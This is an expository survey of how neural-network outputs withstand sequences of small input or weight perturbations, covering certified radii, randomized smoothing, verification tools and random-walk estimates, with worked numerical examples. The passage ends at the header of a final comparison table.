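# Robustness of neural network outputs to sequences of small perturbations

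## What counts as a small change, a sequence and a changed output

A neural network is a function that computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers, called weights. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) writes this function as Φ(x, w), where x is the input and w is the weights. Both are points in continuous spaces. A greyscale image of 10,000 pixels is a point with 10,000 coordinates, and the weights of a billion-weight model are a point with a billion coordinates. Text is discrete, but a language model first turns each piece of it into a vector. Sensor noise or an attacker can change the input slightly. The weights can change slightly when engineers round them to save memory or train them further, or when hardware faults corrupt them. Robustness to sequences of small perturbations concerns how many of these changes can occur, one after another,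 before the output changes.

Much of the interest in this question comes from image classifiers, whose predictions can change after modifications that people barely notice. In Petersen and Zech's example, adding faint noise once to a picture of a panda is enough to change the network's prediction to "wombat". With several changes, the output also depends on whether they add up or cancel, and on who or what chooses them.

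A classifier computes one number for each class, called the logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The margin is the gap between the two largest logits. With only two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign gives the label. The loss is a number that is low when the output agrees with the right answer. For classifiers, it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right class. The gradient of the loss, score or margin is the list of rates at which that quantity changes with each coordinate. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so a small step against the gradient of the margin narrows the margin fastest.

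A perturbation is a change, e, added to the input or the weights. Its size depends on the norm, the rule for measuring it. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. If every pixel of the 10,000-pixel image changes by 0.01, the perturbation has size 0.01 in ℓ∞ and size 1 in ℓ2, so a claim that a network tolerates changes "of size 1" is unclear unless it names the norm. Sizes here are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

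### The distance to the boundary

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where their logits tie, which *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) writes as f_k(x) − f_l(x) = 0. The distance to the boundary, r, is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. In symbols, following *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019),

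r(x) = inf { ‖e‖ : F(x + e) ≠ F(x) },

where F(x) is the predicted class and "inf" is the greatest lower bound of the sizes that qualify.

This formula does not use the correct label, so r is defined even for unlabelled pictures. Petersen and Zech call a perturbed input an adversarial example only if the perturbation is small, the true class stays the same, and the classifier is right before the change and wrong after it. A perturbation that corrects a mistake therefore counts towards r but does not produce an adversarial example.

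Suppose a classifier has weights w = (3, 4) and bias b = −5, and gives an input x the score w·x + b. Its boundary is the line where the score is zero. At x = (3, 1), the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8. The score falls fastest when the input moves straight against w, at a rate equal to the length of w, which is 5. The boundary is therefore 8/5 = 1.6 away in Euclidean distance. In ℓ∞ distance it is only 8/7 ≈ 1.14 away, because both coordinates can move by the full amount at once, which lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7 per unit.

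We can also hold the input fixed and change the weights and bias. For this x the score is 3w₁ + w₂ + b, which is linear in w₁, w₂ and b. Its maximum rate of change is the length of (3, 1, 1), or √11, so the boundary in the space of (w, b) is 8/√11 ≈ 2.41 away. This is larger than the distance of 1.6 for the input, but the two distances are in different spaces with different units, so the comparison doesn't show that the output is more robust to changes in the weights.

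The linear example partly carries over to deep networks with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. The input space of such a network divides into many pieces, and on each piece the score is a linear function plus a constant. The distance to the boundary is then |Φ(x)| / ‖∇Φ(x)‖, the absolute value of the score divided by the length of its gradient, provided that the boundary comes before the edge of the piece containing x. This follows from the construction that Petersen and Zech use for adversarial examples in such networks. If the boundary lies beyond that piece, the formula is only an estimate, and finding r exactly requires a hard search.

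Researchers often want one number for the robustness of a whole classifier. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) uses the average of r over the data. It contrasts this average with the traditional margin of a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier), which is the smallest distance from any training point to the boundary. The average can be large even when some inputs lie almost on the boundary.

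In control theory, which deals with keeping machines and other dynamical systems near a desired state, the stability radius, or "distance to instability", is closely related to r. It applies to a system whose state changes at a rate given by a matrix A times the state, and which settles back to rest after a disturbance. In the simplest case described in *Robustness of Exponential Stability of a Class of Switched Linear Systems* (2022), the stability radius is the largest number δ₀ such that the system still settles when A becomes A + Δ, for every Δ smaller than δ₀. The matrix corresponds to a network's weights, and settling corresponds to an unchanged output. For complex matrices, *Computation of structured stability radii for Dissipative-Hamiltonian systems* (2025) describes the radius as the smallest norm of a perturbation that moves an eigenvalue of the matrix to the imaginary axis, which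 separates motions that die out from motions that grow. This axis corresponds to the boundary at which a network's output changes. The analogy is limited because stability concerns behaviour over unlimited time, while r concerns a single evaluation of the network.

Control theorists also restrict which perturbations they allow. The structured stability radius covers only changes of a prescribed form, such as changes to certain entries of the matrix, and *Subspace Method for the Estimation of Large-Scale Structured Real Stability Radius* (2021) estimates it for large systems. Such a restriction can increase the distance but never decrease it. In the example, the boundary is 8/3 ≈ 2.67 away instead of 1.6 if only the first input coordinate can change, and 8 away instead of 2.41 if only b can change.

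### Kinds of sequence

Changes accumulate when they are all applied to the same input or the same weights. After N changes, an input x becomes x + e₁ + … + e_N, where eᵢ is the i-th change, and changes to weights add up in the same way. For example, repeated fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) accumulates changes to the weights. Changes are separate when each is applied to a different input and doesn't carry over to the next, like new noise in each camera frame.

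The image benchmark ImageNet-P, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), contains two kinds of sequence, each with more than 30 frames. In most sequences, each frame alters the previous one, so that a picture slides sideways one pixel at a time or gradually tilts. In the noise sequences, each frame after the first is a new noisy copy of the clean original. The two kinds need different ways of counting flips, or changes in the predicted class. Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each frame with the previous one when the changes accumulate, and with the clean first frame when the changes are noise. If the predicted labels are panda, panda, panda, wombat, wombat, wombat, the first method gives one flip in five comparisons and the second gives three in five.

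Changes of either kind can also be adaptive, meaning that whoever chooses them sees the effects of earlier changes before choosing the next. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study an adaptive adversary against an agent, a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts and collects reward. At each step t, the adversary adds a perturbation ε_t to the observation, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The square root of the sum of the squared perturbation sizes must stay within a budget B, but the adversary may divide it unevenly across steps. In the video game Pong, for example, it can save its perturbations for when the ball is near the paddle. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses the same sort of total budget. Although the perturbations are separate, each can affect later steps, because a changed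 action leads to a different state, which the agent then observes.

A budget on the joint size of a sequence of perturbations is easy to confuse with the distance they move an input. Four perturbations of size 0.5 have a joint size of √(4 × 0.5²) = 1, but if they accumulate on one input in the same direction, they move it by 2.

The timing of perturbations can matter as much as their size. *Robustness of time-varying systems* (Colonius and Kliemann, 1997) analyses an oscillator, like a weight on a spring, with damping b and an uncertain spring stiffness whose normal value is 1. A constant change in stiffness destabilises the oscillator only at size 1, which removes the restoring force entirely. A change that switches back and forth in step with the motion, like someone pumping a swing, destabilises it at a size of only about πb when the damping is weak, or roughly 0.3 at b = 0.1. The switching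 must match the motion, since faster switching may even stabilise a system, and once b exceeds about 0.405 it is no more destabilising than a constant change. Testing only constant perturbations would therefore badly overstate the size of change a weakly damped oscillator can withstand.

### Random, natural and worst-case changes

The distance r is a worst-case measure. A worst-case perturbation is the perturbation of a given size that changes the output most, and finding it requires some knowledge of the network. A random perturbation has a direction drawn without regard to the network. Natural perturbations, such as a camera shift or a change in brightness, also arise independently of the network, but they are much more likely in some directions than in others. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define perturbation robustness as an average, the probability that the prediction stays the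 same when the change is drawn from a distribution meant to approximate how often such changes occur in the world.

The gap between the average and the worst case can be large. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that neural networks appear robust to random noise, even though for virtually any input some direction leads to a very close decision boundary. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to that one. Control theory has a similar gap. In *Stability radii and Lyapunov exponents* (1990), Colonius and Kliemann find that, for one class of random disturbances, the range in which a system is almost surely stable is in general wider than the worst-case radius.

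The value of r also does not determine the average flip rate. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) gives cases in which two points are equally far from the boundary but have different probabilities of misclassification, because the boundary curves differently around them or the noise is stretched in a different direction. In the worked example, noise that runs mostly parallel to the boundary will seldom change the label, while noise of the same overall size along w may change it often. A measured flip rate therefore cannot be used in place of r, or r in place of a flip rate.

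### When an output counts as changed

The strictest common criterion for a changed classifier output is a new label. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measure how much the ranking of the five most likely classes changes, which can happen while the top label stays the same. For a text generator, a new answer is a better criterion than new wording, but this requires deciding when two wordings give the same answer. For an agent, Kumar and colleagues allow individual actions to change and count a failure only when the expected total reward falls below a threshold. In Pong, for example, a single changed move may not reduce the total reward.

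A change to the weights applies to every input at once, so researchers tend to judge it by whether the average loss over a set of test inputs stays within some tolerance, or by whether the model has lost a capability, such as solving arithmetic problems at a stated rate. Either criterion can miss changed outputs on particular inputs. A separate literature studies the flatness of the loss, meaning how slowly it rises around the trained weights.

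The worked example shows how the criteria differ. Each step has size s = 0.5 and points straight at the boundary. A step in input space lowers the score by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and a step in weight space lowers it by 0.5 × √11 ≈ 1.66. The losses below assume that the positive class is correct and that its probability is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), the usual conversion for two classes.

| Steps taken | Score, input moving | Loss | Score, weights moving | Loss |
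|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.0003 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 0.004 | 6.34 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.05 | 4.68 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 3.03 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −2 | 2.13 | 1.37 | 0.23 |
| 5 | −4.5 | 4.51 | −0.29 | 0.85 |

The label changes at the fourth step in input space and at the fifth in weight space. If a loss above 0.1 counts as a changed output, the change comes one step earlier in each case, at the third and fourth steps. The weight steps also affect other inputs. The input (1, 1) starts with a score of 2, and each weight step aimed at (3, 1) lowers that score by about 0.75, so the label of (1, 1) changes at the third step, two steps before the label of (3, 1) does.

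### The fewest steps, and the actual number

When changes accumulate, N steps of size at most s can move a point at most Ns from where it began. The point must move at least r to change the output, so N must be at least r/s, rounded up to a whole number. For the input, 1.6/0.5 = 3.2, so at least four steps are needed. For the weights, 2.41/0.5 ≈ 4.8, so at least five are needed. Steps along the straight line to the nearest boundary point achieve this minimum. A certified radius R is a proven lower bound on r, so at least R/s steps are needed even when r itself can't be computed.

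The bound r/s does not apply when each perturbation changes a different input in a stream. No number of perturbations of size s will change a label if every input lies further than s from its decision boundary and the outputs do not influence later inputs. In an agent, the outputs do influence later inputs, so r/s does not describe that process either.

Even where the changes accumulate, the actual number of steps may be far larger than r/s. Random steps partly cancel. An attacker who follows the gradient can start in a direction that turns out to be indirect, because the boundary of a deep network curves. Some steps make no progress at all. In the example, the step (−0.4, 0.3) has size 0.5 and runs parallel to the boundary, lowering the first term of the score by 1.2 and raising the second by 1.2. A million such steps would move the input 500,000 units and leave its score at exactly 8. The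 points with that score form a level set, which here is a straight line that never meets the boundary.

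## Certified radius: a distance within which no sequence changes the output

A certificate of robustness is a proof that a classifier gives the same label at every point within some distance R of an input x. The label therefore stays the same throughout any sequence of changes that keeps the input within R of x. This holds however long the sequence is, and even if it doubles back or an attacker chooses each step after seeing the previous output. Moving the input further than R from x takes at least R/s steps of size s.

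The label may well stay the same beyond R. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, describe such certificates as sound but not complete, meaning that an approved input is robust at the stated radius but a rejected input isn't necessarily vulnerable. They also consider inputs that someone altered before the system received them. Euclidean distance is the same in both directions, so a certificate around the altered input also covers the original if the two lie within R of each other. Some changes to text lack this symmetry, so if an attacker inserts words, the certificate around the received text must cover deletions.

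The label can also be guaranteed along a sequence that leaves the first ball. If each new input lies within the certified radius of the one before it, all of them share a label, however far the sequence goes. Each input then needs its own certificate, and computing one takes anywhere from one ordinary run of the network to 100,000 runs or more.

The usual summary of a whole classifier is its certified accuracy at radius R, the share of test inputs that it labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least R.

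### Margin divided by a Lipschitz constant

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d never changes its value by more than L × d. If the margin is m at x and has Lipschitz constant L, it cannot reach zero within a distance m/L of x, so R = m/L is a certified radius. The linear classifier in the previous section had a score of 8 and a constant of 5, so R = 8/5 = 1.6, which is the exact distance to the boundary.

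The exact Lipschitz constant L of a deep network is hard to compute, but an upper bound is easy. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU unit never moves two values further apart. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on L.

A small network has two hidden units, a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and outputs the score a + b − 1. At the input (1, 0.8), a is 1.8, b is 0.2 and the score is 1. The first layer's weights stretch every vector by √2, and the output weights (1, 1) have length √2, so the Lipschitz constant L is at most 2 and the certified radius is 0.5. The nearest boundary point is (0.5, 0.5), about 0.58 away. The certified radius is smaller than this distance because L has to hold everywhere, including where the score is steepest. In deep networks the gap tends to grow with each layer,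 since the direction one layer stretches most is seldom the one the next layer stretches most.

Training can reduce the spectral norms. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) derives a bound on a classifier's error under perturbation that depends partly on these norms. The paper adds a training penalty that makes the weight vectors within a layer less alike, which lowers the layer's spectral norm. Once L is known, each certificate requires a single run of the network. Other certificates use a bound on curvature instead of slope.

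### Bounds passed through the layers

A verifier can instead work out what each layer can produce from the inputs in one region, often an ℓ∞ ball, in which every coordinate may change by up to ε. For the small network at (1, 0.8) with ε = 0.45, x₁ lies between 0.55 and 1.45 and x₂ between 0.35 and 1.25. The sum x₁ + x₂ is then at least 0.9, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.7 and 1.1. So a is at least 0.9, b is at least 0, and the score is at least −0.1. This interval method fails to certify the label, although the true ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is 0.5. It fails because it pairs the lowest possible a with the lowest possible b, and no single input produces both.

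Linear bound propagation avoids much of this loss by tracking how each unit depends on the inputs. The sum x₁ + x₂ is positive throughout the box, so a equals x₁ + x₂ exactly. The sign of x₁ − x₂ varies, so the verifier replaces b with a line that lies below it, which can be α(x₁ − x₂) for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the bound on the score is −0.1 again, but with α = 1 it becomes 2x₁ − 1, which is at least 0.1, so the label cannot change within the box. The tool α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to search for good slopes.

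If no choice of slopes is good enough, the verifier can split the problem into two cases, x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≤ x₂. The network is linear in each case, and the lowest score is 0.1 in both. Verifiers repeat this splitting, known as branch and bound, until they have proved every case or found an input that changes the label. For ReLU networks the method is complete, meaning that it always reaches one of these two results given enough time, but the number of cases can double with each unit whose sign varies.

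An annual competition measures progress in these methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams submitted tools, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout earned nothing. α,β-CROWN won with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, solving about 94% of the 3,373 problems in the regular track.

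That figure is weak evidence about large networks. Almost a third of the problems involve sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 weights. The two vision transformers that classify images have fewer than 80,000 weights each, and the one network with 138 million weights accounts for only 18 problems, some of which change a single pixel. The proofs also depend on the software being correct. The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks use rounded numbers, and the difference can matter very close to a boundary.

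One set of problems in the 2026 competition came from image classifiers that Kaulen had trained for certification. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, one network labelled 83.54% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.04% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, or two grey levels per pixel. At 8/255, a network of the same design had 57.19% ordinary accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy. A wider network at 2/255 had higher ordinary accuracy (85.37%) but lower certified accuracy (60.28%). However, the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of its images, compared with 6.58% for the narrower network, so the wider network may not be less robust.

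### Randomized smoothing

The methods above analyse the network as it is. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from it, one that changes slowly by construction. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, runs the original network f on many such noisy copies, and returns the most common label. In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = argmax_c P( f(x + δ) = c ), with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I).

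Let p be the probability of the winning label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if p is above one half, g keeps its label within a Euclidean distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so a share p of that distribution lies below Φ⁻¹(p).

To see why, picture the noisy copies as a cloud centred on x. The points that f gives the winning label form some set A, which contains a share p of the cloud. If the input moves a distance t, the cloud moves with it, and A may now contain a smaller share. How much smaller depends on the shape of A, which we don't know, so we take the worst case. The share falls most if A is everything behind a flat wall at right angles to the movement, because the cloud then drains out of A as fast as possible. For A to contain a share p of the original cloud, the wall must stand σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead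 of x. After the move it stands σΦ⁻¹(p) − t ahead of the new centre, and the share behind it is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ ).

This reaches one half, the point at which another label could win, when t = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The same radius also follows from a Lipschitz bound. For any network, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, and it is zero at p = 1/2. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by its Lipschitz constant, 1/σ, gives σΦ⁻¹(p) again. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) bases its proof on this property.

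With σ = 0.5 and p at least 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is at least about 2.33 and R is at least about 1.16. Eleven steps of size 0.1, in any directions, therefore cannot change the label. If all the steps go straight towards the imagined wall, the winning label's share falls from 0.99 to 0.91 after five steps and to 0.55 after eleven. A twelfth step would reduce it to 0.47.

The proof makes no assumptions about f, so smoothing works on networks far too large for branch and bound. But the guarantee applies to g, and f may change its label well inside the radius. A system that relies on the certificate therefore has to answer with the vote every time, and the vote is estimated from a sample of noisy copies. In the example, the winning label still has 55% of the probability after eleven steps, but in a sample of 100 copies it would get fewer than half the votes about one time in seven. Practical versions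 use more samples or abstain when the count is close.

The guarantee is also of little use if f classifies noisy inputs poorly. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) smoothed a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5. When the network had been trained only on clean images, the smoothed classifier was correct with a positive certified radius on 8.4% of test images, less than the 10% expected from guessing. When the network had been trained on noisy images, the figure was 63.4%, with 41.4% certified at radius 0.5 and 21.8% at radius 1.

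### Sampling and its ceiling

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network. The standard procedure first runs a small batch of noisy copies to guess the winning label, then runs n fresh copies and counts the number k that receive that label. It replaces p with the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, the value of p for which a count of k or more would have probability α. For any smaller p, a count that high would be even less likely. When 99,100 of 100,000 copies agree and α is 0.001, the bound is just over 0.99, which is the case worked out above.

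If the bound on p is correct, no path inside the ball changes the output, so the risk α that the certificate is wrong does not grow with the number of steps.

Sampling also limits the radius the procedure can prove. If all n copies agree, the lower bound is the value of p for which pⁿ = α. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993, and R is about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.5, that allows at most 19 steps of 0.1, even if f gives every noisy copy the same label. The maximum radius is about 3.2σ with 10,000 samples and only about 4.3σ with a million. The CIFAR-10 results of Sun and colleagues, who used 10,000 samples, show this limit. With σ = 0.25, the maximum radius is 0.8, and certified accuracy drops from 35.30% at radius 0.75 to zero at radius 1.

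This sampling takes a lot of computing time. Cohen and his co-authors reported a speed of about 110 seconds per image on one graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 images from the large photograph collection ImageNet at that speed would take more than 1,500 hours.

### How much noise to add

Adding more noise increases the largest radius that can be certified but makes the images harder to recognise. In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, raising the noise level σ from 0.25 to 1 reduced accuracy at radius zero from 86.61% to 47.98%, but increased certified accuracy at radius 1 from zero to 19.34%. The best σ also varies from image to image.

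An apparent remedy, choosing σ separately for each input, breaks the proof because a slightly moved input may receive a different amount of noise, and the two noise clouds then no longer have the same shape. Sun and colleagues showed that the guarantee still holds as long as σ is constant within the certified ball. Their method uses two smoothed networks. The first selects σ from a short list and has its own certified radius, within which the selection stays the same. The second classifies the image using that σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, and each network gets half of the permitted error rate of 0.001. On one graphics card, this method took 22.58 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.07 for ordinary smoothing.

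The table gives their certified accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent. In the rows with a single σ, a diffusion model removes the noise before an unmodified image classifier processes the image. The dual method uses the same design with a classifier fine-tuned for the purpose. Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin, also varies the noise.

| Method | R = 0 | R = 0.5 | R = 1 | R = 1.5 | R = 2 |
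|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for all images | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| σ = 1 for all images | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual, σ = 0.5 or 1 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The dual method beats Multiscale at the three middle radii, by a relative 8.6% to 17.1%. But a fixed σ of 0.5 does better than the dual method at every radius up to 1.5, without fine-tuning and with less computation. The dual method's advantage is that one system covers the whole range, including a radius of 2, where σ = 0.5 can certify nothing. Someone who only needs to withstand ten steps of size 0.1 would do better with the fixed σ.

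### Cheaper certificates and weaker guarantees

Several recent methods reduce the computation needed for smoothing by giving up some of its guarantee. Park and colleagues train a second, surrogate network to predict from a clean image what share of noisy copies would receive each label. To correct for possible overestimates, they compare its predictions with real counts on held-out images and choose a single amount to subtract from every later prediction. The corrected share goes into the usual formula for R. One run of the surrogate replaces 10,000 runs of the original network, and after roughly 50,000 to 100,000 images this saves more computation than the preparation used.

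On CIFAR-10, the surrogate was correct with a positive radius on 70.26% of images, against 70.88% for full sampling. But both methods ran with a permitted failure rate of 0.25, rather than the 0.001 of the earlier examples, and any positive radius counted. The surrogate's guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same source as the held-out ones, which isn't true of images that an attacker has perturbed. The certified radius applies to the smoothed classifier, so if the surrogate answers at every step of a sequence, its label may change within that radius.

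Lin and colleagues avoid running the network on noisy copies at all. They approximate most of the network by a linear function around the input, calculate how Gaussian noise would spread through it to the logits, and draw 100,000 samples from a distribution fitted to the result. The method cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 seconds to 0.7, and the time for one network on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, from 690.9 seconds to 1.4. They present the resulting radii as formal guarantees and report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 85.4% at radius zero and 75.2% at radius 1.

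It's safer to read the radii of Lin and colleagues as estimates than as certificates in the usual sense. Their confidence bound covers the error from sampling the fitted distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real response to noise. Their theorem on the fitting error applies when the variation in the logits is small, and it contains a constant whose value they don't state. The 85.4% is for a network trained without noise, the same setting in which real sampling gave 8.4%. The two figures cannot both describe the same smoothed classifier.

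Zargarbashi and colleagues state that they give up the pointwise guarantee of an ordinary smoothing certificate, under which the chance that the certificate is wrong is at most α for each input. Their guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over inputs. They use a test that takes little compute, such as whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold, and set the threshold on a calibration sample. If many future inputs are each altered by up to a radius r, at most a share α of them should pass the test despite a changed label.

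The calibration must allow for perturbations that are not in the sample, and the smoothing formula gives the size of that allowance. With α = 0.05, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, a failure rate of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5), or about 2.7%, can rise to 5% after the worst perturbation. In the simplest version of the method, the threshold must therefore keep failures on the noisy calibration images below roughly 2.7%.

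At these settings on ImageNet, full smoothing certified 70.06% of images, using 1,950 runs of the network per certificate. The faster test certified 56.11% with a single run. Both methods needed another 50 runs to find the label by vote. Running the faster test first, then full smoothing on every image that failed it, certified 72.35% with an average of 779 runs per certificate. The 2.29% gained over full smoothing alone are images that only the faster test certified.

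A marginal guarantee does not show that a particular input can withstand R/s steps. The 5% of failures may all be in one class or one group of users, and an attacker who can choose which inputs to alter may look for those. The bound of Jin and colleagues has a similar limitation because it concerns a classifier's average error over the whole data distribution. A marginal guarantee is much better suited to a system that handles many inputs and can tolerate a known rate of failure than to a single important decision.

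### Radii in different norms

Every certified radius is measured in a particular norm. Gaussian noise suits the Euclidean norm, and other kinds of noise suit other norms. For the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, Lin and colleagues report that an earlier method with uniform noise reached 59.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1. They report 33.2% and 38.8% for two methods with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise.

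Converting a certified radius from one norm to another may lose much of the guarantee. In d dimensions, a Euclidean radius of R covers simultaneous changes to all coordinates only up to R/√d each. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 coordinates, so a Euclidean radius of 1 covers less than one grey level per pixel if all pixels may change at once. In the other direction, an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 0.008, because a Euclidean step may fall entirely on one coordinate. A single Euclidean step of 0.1 could therefore leave the ℓ∞ ball.

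The conversion also allows a rough comparison between smoothing and bound propagation on CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072. A Euclidean radius of 0.5 covers changes of 2/255 per pixel, so Sun and colleagues' figures for σ = 0.25 imply a certified accuracy of at least 57.02% at 2/255, compared with 66.04% for Kaulen's network. Covering 8/255 requires a Euclidean radius of about 1.74. At 1.75 the dual method certifies 8.83% of images, while the network trained for verification reaches 35.49% at 8/255. Smoothing therefore does far worse against many small changes spread over all the pixels, at least when its guarantee comes through this conversion. Smoothing does better on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 0.14, where Zargarbashi and colleagues give it 56.08% certified accuracy and quote 35.0% for a 2023 method by Hu and co-authors that needs only one run of a somewhat different network.

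## Random and natural sequences of small input changes

Certified radii hold even if an attacker chooses every change. Sensor noise and changes in lighting are not chosen to cause errors, and random changes can usually be much larger than adversarial ones before the predicted label changes. The difference depends on the number of input coordinates, d, and on how flat the decision boundary is. The effects of natural changes such as camera movement are harder to calculate, so researchers count how often the label changes.

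### One random direction

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance r from the input. The shortest path to it runs along the normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary. The squares of a random unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so its component along the normal is typically about 1/√d. Moving a distance t in that random direction therefore brings the input only about t/√d closer to the boundary, so reaching it takes a distance of about r√d. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 coordinates, √d is about 388.

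Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this relation and extended it to searches that are only partly random. In their semi-random setting, an attacker searches a random m-dimensional subspace for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The normal's projection onto this subspace has about √(m/d) of the normal's length, so the distance to the boundary within the subspace is about r√(d/m). This equals r when m = d and r√d when m = 1. An attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as large as an unrestricted attacker does.

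For a single random direction, r√d is only a rough estimate of the distance to the boundary, because some directions run almost parallel to it. The median distance is about 1.5r√d. For one flat boundary, the theorem guarantees with 90% probability only that the distance lies between 0.31 and 33 times r√d. For subspaces of m ≥ 250 dimensions, the range narrows to between 0.89 and 1.14 times r√(d/m). These figures assume that the input can move either way along the random line, since one way leads away from a flat boundary and never meets it.

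Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four trained image classifiers, using 1,000 images for each. They searched for the smallest label-changing perturbation in the whole space and in random subspaces of dimension m, with m between d and d/100. The ratio of the subspace perturbation's size to the whole-space perturbation's size was, on average, between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted √(d/m). The smallest subspaces had about 8 dimensions for pictures of handwritten digits and 1,500 for ImageNet, so these averages don't test the formula for a single random direction. They also built a perturbation from randomly placed copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". It changed the network's label to "pineapple", although the words were too faint to see in the picture.

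### How flat the boundary must be

A curved boundary can bend towards or away from the input before a perturbation in a random direction reaches it. If the boundary is part of a sphere of radius ρ, moving sideways by t shifts it by about t²/(2ρ). For t = r√(d/m), the shift is about r²d/(2ρm), which is small compared with r only if ρ is much larger than rd/(2m).

The condition that Fawzi and colleagues use has the same form. They press the largest possible ball against each point of the boundary, from both sides, and define the curvature κ as 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls. Their result holds if

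κr ≤ (0.2/ζ) × (m/d),

where ζ is close to 1 for large m. With m = d/100, the smallest ball must have a radius of at least about 500r. For a single random direction the condition is much stricter, because ζ is above 1,000 at the 90% level used above. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, the radius would have to be about 17 million times r. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a more curved boundary may still follow the √d rule. It also applies separately to each pair of classes, which means that sharp corners where three classes meet do not violate it.

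Fawzi and colleagues could not measure κ directly in so many dimensions, so they drew flat slices through the boundaries near randomly chosen images. The boundaries were nearly straight except at the corners. The curvature they estimated from one set of slices satisfied the condition for m = d/1,000. This supports the result for moderately large subspaces, but a slice in a random direction can easily miss the direction in which a boundary bends most.

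### A random walk towards the boundary

In a random walk, every step has size s and a new random direction. Each step's component towards the boundary averages zero and has a typical size of s/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. Steps towards and away from the boundary partly cancel, so the net progress after N steps is typically about s√(N/d), compared with Ns if every step were aimed at the boundary.

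A walk may cross the boundary and then wander back. By symmetry, a walk that has just reached a flat boundary is equally likely to finish on either side of it, so the chance of having crossed by step N is twice the chance of being on the far side at step N. The net progress closely follows a normal distribution, which gives

P(crossed by step N) = 2 × [1 − Φ((r/s)√(d/N))],

where Φ is the same function as in the smoothing formula. The probability reaches one half when (r/s)√(d/N) is 0.674, so the median number of steps to the first crossing is

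N ≈ 2.2 × d × (r/s)².

Halving the step size doubles the number of aimed steps but quadruples the number of random ones.

The table compares four ways of choosing steps of s = 0.05 for a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a flat boundary at r = 0.25. The last two rows give medians.

| Choice of steps | Distance from the start at the crossing | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
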